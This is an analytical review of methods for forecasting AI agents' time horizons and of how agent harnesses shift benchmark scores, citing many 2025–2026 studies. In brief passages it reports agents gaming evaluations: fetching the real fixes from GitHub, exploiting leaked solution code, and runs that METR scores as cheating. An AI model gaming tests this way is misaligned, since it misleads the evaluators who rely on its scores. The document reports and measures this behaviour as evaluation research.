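Most forecasts of time horizons fit a line to past horizons by date and extend it into the future. One alternative predicts horizons from computing power, and another uses a capability score from other benchmarks. All three methods were tested in 2026, when horizons grew faster than most forecasters had expected.

### A model driven by compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to horizons if developers stopped increasing their compute so quickly. Their model has two equations:

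Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

- Y is the 50% time horizon, and t is time.
- C is the compute used to train a model.
- A is the quality of the algorithms, expressed as a multiplier on compute. If A doubles, a developer needs only half the training compute for the same result.
- F is any smooth function that turns this "effective compute", AC, into a horizon.
- E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. λ sets how much extra experiments speed up algorithmic progress, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

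Write g for a growth rate, with a subscript for the quantity that grows. The first equation gives

g_Y = ε(g_A + g_C)

where ε is the percentage rise in the horizon when effective compute rises by 1%. Dividing the second equation by A shows that g_A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. If E grows steadily, g_A settles at the rate that keeps this ratio constant, because slower growth in A would raise the ratio and speed A up, and faster growth would slow it down. The ratio is constant when βg_A = λg_E, so g_A = (λ/β)g_E. If training compute and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, then

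g_Y = ε(1 + λ/β)g

Whitfill and colleagues take as given that horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. If so, ε must also have been constant, and halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of horizons. They estimate ε at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. These values imply that horizons grow about 0.9 times as fast as compute, which is close to the nearly equal rates recorded at OpenAI.

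The two trends alone can't establish the causal claim, because any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years will look proportional, even if they are unrelated. The claim depends on the two equations, so comparing models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute gives more useful evidence.

### The check on Llama and Qwen

If ε is constant, log horizon should be linear in log compute for such models, with the same slope for every family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on 30 data points from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute. They fitted one slope to all the data but let each combination of family and benchmark have its own starting level. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after removing the differences in level (the shared-slope R²).

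The points levelled off at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest model with relatively little data for its size. Correcting for this with the compute adjustment that Pimpale and colleagues used raised R² to 0.949. A curve with diminishing returns fitted slightly better, at 0.972, but it has an extra parameter.

This support is weaker than it looks from the R² values. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and though they measured Llama models on METR's tasks, they did so less carefully than METR usually does. To a large extent, then, the check confirms that benchmark scores rise regularly with compute within a model family, which Ruan and colleagues had already found. It also tests only the first equation, not whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, and neither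 model family consists of reasoning models. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

They also used the slope to estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, so these data are very weak evidence of how much of the growth in horizons comes from compute and how much from algorithms.

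The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would be delayed by seven years. Delays are longer for more distant milestones because more of the growth needed to reach them falls after the slowdown. With diminishing returns, a one-week horizon would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

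### The compute model in 2026

Agents have probably passed the one-week milestone already. The November 2026 reports of agents finishing work-week tasks came well before the projected slowdown in compute, so they don't contradict the idea that a slowdown would matter. But they show that horizons grew much faster than the trend used as the baseline for the model's delays.

In the model, horizons can grow faster only if compute grows faster. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page on METR's measurements, horizons have doubled every 129 days since 2023 (95% confidence interval 104 to 158). The original trend was a doubling every 207 days, so growth became about 1.6 times as fast. In Whitfill and colleagues' compute series for OpenAI, compute grows at a roughly constant exponential rate through 2025. If both descriptions are right, either ε increased or algorithms began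 to improve faster than experimental compute alone would predict.

More direct evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR's staff spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

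Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. This fits Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains.

A defender of the compute model could reply that experimental compute may also have grown faster, which would speed up algorithmic progress. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out. The guess about AI assistance is harder to fit into the main model, because assistance is a form of research labour and the model has no term for labour. Outsiders can't examine the basis for the guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic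 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Whitfill and colleagues consider labour in an appendix. If the number of human staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year and labour has about two-thirds of the weight in research, halving the growth of compute reduces horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. This correction assumes that labour grows at the pace of hiring, and it would be far too small if AI multiplied each researcher's output within a year.

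Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much labour would have to increase at Anthropic to double the overall pace of progress. Since training compute isn't growing faster, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute each have a weight of one-half, labour must rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the figure to about 10 because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. But with a weight of two-thirds on labour, the same calculation gives about 3 to 5 times before the adjustment for easier ideas.

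Adding a labour term doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. The AI Futures Project, whose model includes AI speeding up research, reads METR's report as implying a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

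None of this refutes the compute model, which was meant to apply only while compute, not labour, limits research, and to stop applying once AI research labour could sustain progress by itself. Events at Anthropic suggest that this restriction has started to matter, though AECI does not measure time horizons and most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Compute could still explain individual jumps. Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos Preview was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute.

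### Converting a capability score into hours

An index of general capability can be used to predict time horizons without settling what causes progress. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that 5 points on its index matched about one doubling of the horizon. Before April 2024, the best score on the index rose by 8.3 points a year, which implies a doubling time of 7.2 months. Afterwards it rose by 15.5 points a year, which implies 3.9 months. METR estimated doubling times of about 7 months for the long-run trend and 4.3 months for models since 2023.

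The match is good, but it isn't independent evidence for the rule, because the rule came from comparing the same two series. Across models, the horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6% of METR's tasks solved, so its logarithm is close to a rescaled test score. The index is also close to a rescaled test score, so we would expect the two to move together.

The rule is less precise for individual models. At the end of 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost identical index scores, 150.0 and 149.9, so the rule would predict the same horizon for both. On METR's newer suite, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 3.5 hours and Opus 4.5 about 4.9 hours. The index scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gave Opus 4.5 a 90% interval from 146.6 to 152.6. Across that interval, the predicted horizon varies by a factor of 2.3, before allowing for any error in the rule itself.

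In February 2026, one forecaster tried a more careful conversion from benchmark scores to time horizons for two new models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, before METR had published their horizons. The forecaster added four recent benchmarks (SWE-bench Pro, ARC-AGI-2, GDPval-AA and Terminal-Bench 2.0) to Epoch AI's index and refitted it to estimate each model's capability. The forecaster then fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, using eight models released in 2025 after o3 and giving stronger models more weight. The line matched GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 very closely, but it had been fitted to models of that generation.

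The two new models had only one benchmark in common, Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Codex scored 65% and Opus 63%. The rest of the comparison depended on the fit's difficulty estimates for the other benchmarks. Opus had done extremely well on ARC-AGI-2, which had the highest estimated difficulty, so its predicted horizon was far longer than Codex's. The forecaster distrusted this result because Anthropic had published no SWE-bench Pro score for Opus and might have chosen benchmarks that suited its model. The forecaster instead guessed that the two horizons would be close.

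Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores. Its results made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-bench Pro look harder, which lowered the estimate for Opus and raised the one for Codex. After the refit, Codex came out slightly ahead. Neither model had changed, and neither had any new scores. The table shows 50% horizons in hours, with 95% confidence intervals where available:

| Model | Followers' average prediction | Forecaster's guess before the refit | Refitted line | METR's measurement |
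|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9 | 8.7 | Slightly below Codex | 12.0 (5.3 to 61) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 8.7 | 8.25 | Slightly above Opus | About 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | None | 11 | 6.4 (3.9 to 11.6) |

The measurements for Opus and Gemini come from Metavert, and the figure for Codex from the news site Aigazine. METR first reported about 14.5 hours for Opus, then corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure in March.

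The original fit put Opus and Codex in the right order, and the refit, with more data, reversed them. The forecaster also moved the estimate for Opus in the wrong direction because of reasonable doubts about selective reporting. But the Opus result is a weak test of the method's accuracy, because METR's interval for Opus is wide enough to include every prediction in the table. The prediction for Gemini is the most informative. METR didn't publish that model's horizon until April, and the predicted 11 hours was 1.7 times the measured value, near the top of the interval. The forecaster had expected some overestimate, since Gemini 3 Pro had fallen 18.5% short of its fitted value. Reducing the prediction by 18.5% would have given about 9 hours, which is still too high.

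### Extending the calendar

Cotra's January 2026 forecast, with its median of 24 hours for the end of the year, relied mainly on dates. The longest measured horizon at the time was about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. How far a date forecast goes from there depends almost entirely on which past period supplies the doubling time. These are the results of extending the horizon of Opus 4.5, 4.9 hours, from its release in November 2025 to the end of 2026:

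| Doubling time | Source of the trend | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Models since 2019, original suite | 19 hours |
| 165 days | Models since 2023, original suite | 27 hours |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, newer suite | 41 hours |

Cotra's median lies between the first two rows. METR published the figure in the third row about two weeks after her forecast. The change from 165 to 131 days didn't require any new models. On the newer tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the line between them steeper.

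The forecast looked too low within weeks. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra noted that, of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. By March, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. She now guessed that the horizon would be more than 100 hours, if it could be measured.

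That revision relied heavily on one noisy measurement. The 131-day trend predicts a horizon of about 7 hours for a model released when Opus 4.6 was, which is within Opus 4.6's confidence interval. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, released around the same time, had measured horizons of 6.4 and 5.7 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached 17.4 hours in April, so the Opus 4.6 result wasn't simply a fluke. But if the work week reported in November means 40 hours, Cotra's first median was too low, her revision was too high, and the best forecast so far is the one in the third row of the table.

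Even that verdict depends on how METR scores cheating. Metavert reports three possible horizons that METR gave for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, none of which METR considered robust. The horizon is 11.3 hours if runs with cheating count as failures, 71 hours if METR leaves them out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The lowest figure is less than half of Cotra's original median, and the highest is far above her revised guess.

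Cotra also doubts that the horizon will remain a meaningful measure for much longer tasks. An hour of debugging is a job for one person, but several people can usually divide a month-long project. Agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might therefore make steady progress on projects of almost any size, with some planning and others carrying out the parts. She expects this to work only partly, because dividing a six-month project precisely enough might itself take two months. If it works well, an accurate forecast of the horizon could still greatly understate what a team of agents can do.

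### The acceleration of 2024

A straight line fitted to dates assumes a constant rate of progress, but there is good statistical evidence that the rate changed. Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to the best score on its index from December 2021 to December 2025. The lines fit best with a break in April 2024, when the slope nearly doubled. The 90% interval is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the increase and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Epoch AI also found that growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024.

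Two lines fit better than one in 90% of Epoch AI's resampled datasets by one standard criterion, and in about 80% by a stricter one. But the analysis included only 17 record-setting models and didn't compare a sudden break with smoothly accelerating growth.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made that comparison. It fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and tested each on models released after those in the fit, mainly by its error over the following six months. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, generally gave the best forecasts of the index, the logarithm of the horizon and a combined mathematics score. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data don't establish the shape of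 the growth.

The best forecast based on release dates therefore also uses whether a model is a reasoning model. Forecasters could not have used this distinction in advance, because fitting a separate line for reasoning models requires several of them. In early 2024, a forecaster working from release dates would have had no warning of the change. The label "reasoning model" also covers several things that changed within a few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computation at the time of use.

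### Could the measurements have produced it?

A sceptic can attribute both accelerations to the choice of benchmarks rather than to faster progress. Many of the index's benchmarks from 2024 or later test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills developers trained reasoning models for. Their slopes are also about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older benchmarks. Adding them may have weighted the index towards the newest models' strengths, so that specialised gains counted as general ones.

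METR's original suite could have had a similar effect because it combines very short tasks with much longer ones. Suppose a long task consists of 20 steps that must all succeed. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its score on single-step tasks rises by 5 points, but its chance of completing the long task rises from 12% to 36%. Steady improvement would look slow while models were mastering the short tasks and fast once they moved on to the long ones. If both measures began to depend more on multi-step work at about the time reasoning models appeared, neither independently confirms the other.

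WeirdML, the fourth measure in Epoch AI's comparison, showed no acceleration. This fits the sceptical explanation, because WeirdML is a single benchmark with a fairly shallow slope and doesn't combine older and newer tests. It also fits Epoch AI's explanation, because WeirdML gives models five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers haven't focused on in reinforcement learning. A real acceleration might also have gone undetected, because there is only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

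The sceptical explanation fits later progress less well. Once all the leading models had mastered the short tasks, the join between short and long tasks could no longer speed up the trend. METR's estimate for Anthropic compares progress since October 2025 with progress since March 2024, so most of its baseline comes after the supposed distortion. However, new benchmarks could have skewed AECI again. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered whether the gap between 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

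Whether METR keeps the same tasks matters more for predicting its next published horizon than what caused the 2024 break. In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks, and the doubling time fell from 4.3 to 3.6 months. The previous change of suite had shortened it more, from 165 to 131 days (about 5.4 to 4.3 months), so some of the latest acceleration could come from the new tasks.

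## How far a fixed model's score moves when its harness changes

Forecasts from loss, compute, test scores or release dates either leave out the harness or assume it will stay much the same. The risk of doing this depends on how far a model's score moves when only the harness changes. In published comparisons, the difference ranges from almost nothing to more than 50 percentage points. Popular coding harnesses often score within a few points of each other on bug fixes, but the gaps can be much larger on other tasks, with weaker models, or when a harness doesn't fit the benchmark.

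### Three coding harnesses, with reruns as the control

An unchanged agent's score varies between runs because the model's responses are partly random. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites earlier work finding that ten runs of the same agent on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to 6 points. Most comparisons run each combination of model and harness only once or twice, so they can't separate a small harness effect from this variation. Liu and Han reran the same agents to test whether a new harness changed the results more than a rerun did.

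The study tested Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, all as their developers ship them. Claude Code and OpenCode send long instructions, provide separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, and condense the history when it grows too long. mini-SWE-agent provides only a shell and stops when the history no longer fits in the context window. Seven models ran in all three harnesses on the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that take a developer more than an hour. Four of the models also ran on the easier tasks. The agents had no internet access, because in early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts.

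The table shows the percentage of easier tasks solved. Where a cell has two numbers, the second is a rerun.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.4 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9, 84.3 | 82.7, 80.9 | 82.7, 84.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1 | 79.3 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6 | 71.5, 70.3 | 69.7 |

Claude Code sends the most text at each step and mini-SWE-agent the least, yet their average scores across the four models differ by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored similarly in all three harnesses on spreadsheet editing (87.0% to 88.8%) and data analysis (71.3% to 76.0%).

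There were two notable exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode fell 8 to 9 points behind the other harnesses on the easier tasks. Liu and Han connect this to OpenCode not asking the model to continue responses that hit the output length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks over two runs. Luck may have contributed, because this was the largest gap in 21 such comparisons and the set had only 45 tasks. OpenCode's lead was 1.8 points on the easier tasks and about 3 points on both sets combined.

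Strong models in their developers' own harnesses gave a similar result on *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work on the software that runs AI models for users. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent, averaged over three runs of 53 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.6% in OpenAI's Codex, and Opus 5 scored 69.8% in Claude Code. These gaps of one task and three tasks are weak evidence that mini-SWE-agent is better, but they give no sign that the developers' own harnesses have an advantage.

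### METR's comparison of time horizons

In February 2026, METR checked whether its own harnesses were understating time horizons. Critics had suspected this because companies put so much work into Claude Code and Codex. METR's usual harnesses are ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts and sees the result. Before each action, Triframe calls the model once for strategic advice and several times to propose actions, then makes further calls to rate the proposals. It executes the action with the highest rating.

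METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. It added runs of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on the newer task suite. It then resampled the data many times and recalculated the horizons to see how much the results depended on chance. Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex had a longer horizon than Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

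A faulty setup could have hidden a real advantage, so METR read the transcripts of tasks on which the companies' harnesses did much worse than its own. Some failures were technical. For example, the scoring code had rejected correct answers for containing extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs. It also screened all runs for cheating.

Another possibility was that Claude Code and Codex needed more tokens. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 had 16 million. Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code still seemed to be improving near the limit, so METR ran it again with 32 million, but the horizon barely changed.

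The transcripts show possible reasons why the commercial harnesses did no better. Companies design them mainly for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes kept to its initial plan after finding that the solution was poor. In one task that limited the number of queries, it repeatedly used up most of them in a script that didn't print the answers.

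This is good evidence against a very large gain, but the test was probably too imprecise to detect a modest one, such as a 30% longer horizon. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, that equals about a month and a half of progress. METR thinks small changes to its setup, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, could help Claude Code and Codex moderately. A version of GPT-5 trained specifically for Codex might also do better in that harness. Earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not found major improvements either. Preliminary results also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe, so the commercial harnesses were compared with the better of METR's two for each model.

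### Five stock harnesses on four benchmarks

Repeated runs don't always show small differences. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, mainly studied how well models can improve harnesses, but they also tested five existing harnesses without changing them. Each benchmark had one fixed model, and every harness ran on the same tasks three times. These are the average scores in percent:

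| Harness | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GAIA | OfficeQA | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 60.7 | 46.9 | 72.7 | 43.4 |
| Goose | 43.4 | 20.7 | 50.5 | 61.5 |
| OpenHands SDK | 39.3 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 65.7 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 36.4 | 17.2 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Terminus 2 | 33.3 | 20.2 | 68.7 | 43.9 |

OfficeQA asks questions about office documents, and BrowseComp-Plus requires research in a fixed collection of texts. The gap between the best and worst harness is 27 points on Terminal-Bench and 34 on GAIA. No harness is best on all four benchmarks. OpenCode comes first on Terminal-Bench and last on BrowseComp-Plus, while mini-SWE-agent comes first on BrowseComp-Plus and last on GAIA. The harnesses' average scores across the benchmarks span a narrower range, from 42% to 57%, so much of the variation comes from how well a harness suits the kind of task.

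Variation between reruns can't explain the Terminal-Bench gap, because the standard errors across the three rounds are only 1 to 3 points. Task selection is a bigger concern because the split has only 36 tasks. Each is worth almost 3 points, so a different 36 could give a noticeably different gap.

OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent were within a few points of each other in most of Liu and Han's tests, but here they are 24 points apart on Terminal-Bench and 30 on GAIA. One likely reason is that a shell is enough to find and repair a bug, while GAIA also involves web pages and various kinds of files, for which other tools may help. The choice of models also left more room for differences. Ursekar and colleagues deliberately picked models that would score in the middle of the range in a basic harness, and the GAIA runs used GPT-5.4 mini, a small model. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved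 over 90% of the easier SWE-bench tasks in every harness, so no harness could score much higher than the others. Time limits may also matter, since a run that times out scores zero.

### Similar scores, different token use

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran Goose, OpenCode and the OpenHands SDK on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark related to Terminal-Bench. They gave the three harnesses largely the same instructions and 15 minutes per task, but ran each combination of model and harness only once. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% to 50% of the tasks, depending on the harness, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% to 46%. Even the largest gap between harnesses, 8 points, has a 95% interval of 0 to 18 points.

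Token use differed far more. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task, including those from failed attempts, and OpenCode used 1.15 million, about 41 times as many. The ratio with MiniMax M2.5 was almost the same. The number of turns explains little of the difference, since OpenCode took only about a fifth more turns with Qwen and a tenth more with MiniMax.

The harnesses may count tokens differently, however. Goose's total averages about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. Goose's figure is implausibly low for an agent that reads files, because a harness normally resends the instructions and accumulated history at every turn. Vats and Golev mention token accounting as one possible cause of the gap, but they call the ratio robust because Goose does report a total. If that total leaves out the resent text, the real gap could be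 much smaller than 40-fold.

Other comparisons found smaller but still substantial differences. Liu and Han calculated costs from each run's tokens and the model's list price. For some models, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but for one it cost three to four times as much. In *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, the research institute imec tested Codex, Claude Code and a harness called Pi on 64 coding tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash solved 32 or 33 tasks with each harness, but computing cost about $23 with Codex and $45 with the other two. Qwen3.8-27B solved between 28 and 33 tasks.

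imec's comparison flatters Pi, because it leaves out runs in which agents using Pi got stuck and produced repetitive text until a four-hour limit. Someone who installed Pi would have had to deal with those failures. They are also the kind of harness effect that a comparison of solve rates ought to capture.

The types of failure in Vats and Golev's runs also differed by harness. In the OpenHands SDK, the agent more often accepted a wrong solution or ran out of turns. Vats and Golev describe OpenCode's typical failure as running out of time, but in their breakdown more of its failures are classed as faulty reasoning, as are Goose's. The evidence for a distinctive failure pattern is therefore stronger for OpenHands than for OpenCode.

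### Claw-SWE-Bench

The best-known large figure comes from Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*. They wanted to know whether general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, could repair software. They assembled 350 tasks in eight programming languages and ran five harnesses with two models. Every combination had essentially the same task instructions, an hour per task and one attempt. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved:

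| Harness | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 73.4 | 66.0 |
| hermes-agent | 71.1 | 62.6 |
| zeroclaw | 70.3 | 58.3 |
| GenericAgent | 63.1 | 38.6 |
| nanobot | 60.9 | 47.4 |

The paper reports that the choice of harness moved scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. The harness figure is the gap between OpenClaw and GenericAgent with Qwen 3.6-flash. With GLM 5.1, a stronger model, the gap was only 12.5 points. The model figure is the range of nine models in OpenClaw, from 48.6% for Seed 2.0-mini to 78.0% for GPT 5.5.

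These ranges depend heavily on the weakest entries. Without Seed 2.0-mini, the models' range falls to 16.6 points, and among the four best models it is 6.3. Without GenericAgent, the harnesses' range with Qwen falls to 18.6. The full ranges therefore don't establish that harnesses and models affect scores about equally in general. But a 27-point range is much too large for chance on 350 tasks, so some harnesses in public use score far lower than others with the same model.

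Early stopping probably explains part of the gap. With Qwen, GenericAgent ran for an average of 321 seconds per task, half as long as OpenClaw, and generated less than 40% as many output tokens. With GLM 5.1, it ran almost as long as OpenClaw and scored only 10 points lower. nanobot caps runs at 30 turns, while OpenClaw averaged more than 80 with either model. The cap may have ended some of nanobot's runs too soon, although harnesses don't all count turns the same way. With GLM 5.1, zeroclaw scored within a point of hermes-agent, even though zeroclaw has a cap of 50 turns and hermes-agent has a cap of 300.

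Zheng and colleagues also tested how much the score depends on the adapter, the code that connects a harness to the benchmark. SWE-bench's grader accepts only a patch, a file that lists each changed line in a strict format. The full adapter lets the agent edit files and then creates the patch automatically. With a bare adapter, the model must write the patch itself as its final answer. OpenClaw with GLM 5.1 scored 73.4% with the full adapter and 19.1% with the bare one.

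Most of that 54-point gap has little to do with understanding code. The grader could not apply 69.1% of the patches from the bare adapter, often because of a wrong line number or a missing line break. Of the about 108 patches it could apply, 67 (62%) solved the task, so the 19.1% score greatly understates GLM 5.1's ability to fix bugs. The bare adapter also lacked the detailed instructions and some of the workspace preparation, so the patch format may not account for the whole gap.

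### Public leaderboards

On a public leaderboard, each team chooses its own harness, prompts and settings, so comparisons are less controlled. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collected Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores for 20 models that had results in at least three harnesses. The median gap between a model's best and worst score was 13.6 points, and 14 of the models had a gap of at least 10 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% in Google's Gemini CLI and 80.2% in TongAgents.

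The range for Claude Opus 4.6 was wider still in March 2026, when Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, compared their own harness with the leaderboard. They had built a system in which a coding agent reads the code, scores and logs of earlier harnesses and writes new ones. The table combines some of the scores they list with figures from the survey on how the runs went:

| Harness for Claude Opus 4.6 | Score, % | Median input tokens per run | Runs that timed out, % |
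|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 58.0 | No data | No data |
| Terminus 2 | 62.9 | 79,400 | 18.2 |
| Mux | 66.5 | 213,000 | 10.3 |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7 | 618,600 | 18.2 |
| Meta-Harness | 76.4 | 755,000 | 7.9 |
| ForgeCode | 81.8 | No data | No data |

The range is 23.8 points, from Claude Code to ForgeCode. But Lee and colleagues could not reproduce ForgeCode's score from its public code, and they suspect it depends on components outside the published repository. Without ForgeCode, the range is 18.4 points. ForgeCode's score may still be correct, but outsiders can't tell what produced the extra 5 points or whether it would help on other tasks.

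The leading harnesses also had an advantage that Claude Code, a general product, probably lacked, because several teams have worked specifically on raising their Terminal-Bench scores. Lee and colleagues searched for better harnesses on the same 89 tasks they used for the final score. They explain that the benchmark is too small and expensive to split, and they checked the new code for answers to particular tasks. This check can catch stored answers, but not a general-looking rule that happens to suit these tasks.

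Scores can differ even more between papers. On WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on copies of websites, GPT-4o's scores in the survey range from 19.2% to 54.6%, depending on the harness. The papers also differed in how agents saw the page, which browser actions they could take, how much they could search and how often they could retry. The 35-point range therefore reflects all of these differences, and it is hard to tell which mattered.

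### The CORE-Bench episode

On CORE-Bench Hard, a better harness and better grading together more than doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score. The model scored 42% when the benchmark's maintainers first ran it in their standard harness, CORE-Agent, and 78% in Claude Code. The maintainers then corrected grading errors, which raised the Claude Code score to 95%.

The change of harness accounts for 36 of the 53 points between 42% and 95%, and the corrected grading accounts for the other 17. Comparing 95% with 42% would exaggerate the harness effect, because the 42% came from the original grading, which may have rejected some correct answers from CORE-Agent too. Even so, 36 points is a very large gain from software that was already available when the maintainers published the 42% score.

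METR also tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and found no gain over its own simple loop. The results probably differ because CORE-Agent, the harness Claude Code was compared with on CORE-Bench, apparently limited the model's score more than METR's loop did. The tasks also differed, and Claude Code may be particularly well suited to installing and running a paper's code. Either way, Claude Code doesn't add a fixed number of points to a model's score.

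### Why the spreads differ

Managing context is one of the main functions of a harness, and it matters most when the context window is small relative to the task. Liu and Han cite a study in which better context management nearly doubled a small model's score when the model could see only 20,000 tokens. When the window is large and the task is short, the full history may fit anyway, so context management would help little. This could help explain why mini-SWE-agent, which has no context management, did so well on SWE-bench Verified.

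Sending more context may also help. On Terminal-Bench, Terminus-KIRA and Terminus 2 timed out equally often with Claude Opus 4.6, but Terminus-KIRA sent the model almost eight times as many tokens and scored 12 points higher. The extra tokens may not have caused the whole gain, because the harnesses differ in other ways. More context doesn't always raise the score, either. In imec's test, GLM-5.3-Flash received 2.5 times as much input in Claude Code as in Codex and solved one fewer task.

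Time limits can account for a large part of some score gaps between harnesses. Meta-Harness scored 13.5 points higher than Terminus 2 and timed out on 7.9% of runs instead of 18.2%. If every run that timed out failed, Terminus 2 succeeded on 77% of the runs it finished. If the tasks that timed out were also no harder than the rest, timing out as rarely as Meta-Harness would have raised its score to about 71%, closing 8 of the 13.5 points. The real effect is probably smaller, since runs on harder tasks are more likely to time out.

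Some harnesses may also make it easier to find the answer without solving the problem. Zheng and colleagues found that some of their test environments still contained later versions of the code, including the fix. When they removed those versions from the 300 tasks in languages other than Python, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points, while GPT 5.5's changed by about 1 point or less. They ran both models in OpenClaw, so the comparison doesn't measure a harness effect. But a harness that offers web search or encourages an agent to read a project's history could raise a model's score by helping it find an existing fix.

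Training can tie a model to a particular harness. Liu and Han cite work in which models fine-tuned on runs from one harness lost up to 29 points when they moved to another, while base models' scores varied far less. The loss comes from a mismatch between the new harness's tools and the ones the model learned to use, so the same harness may work well for other models.

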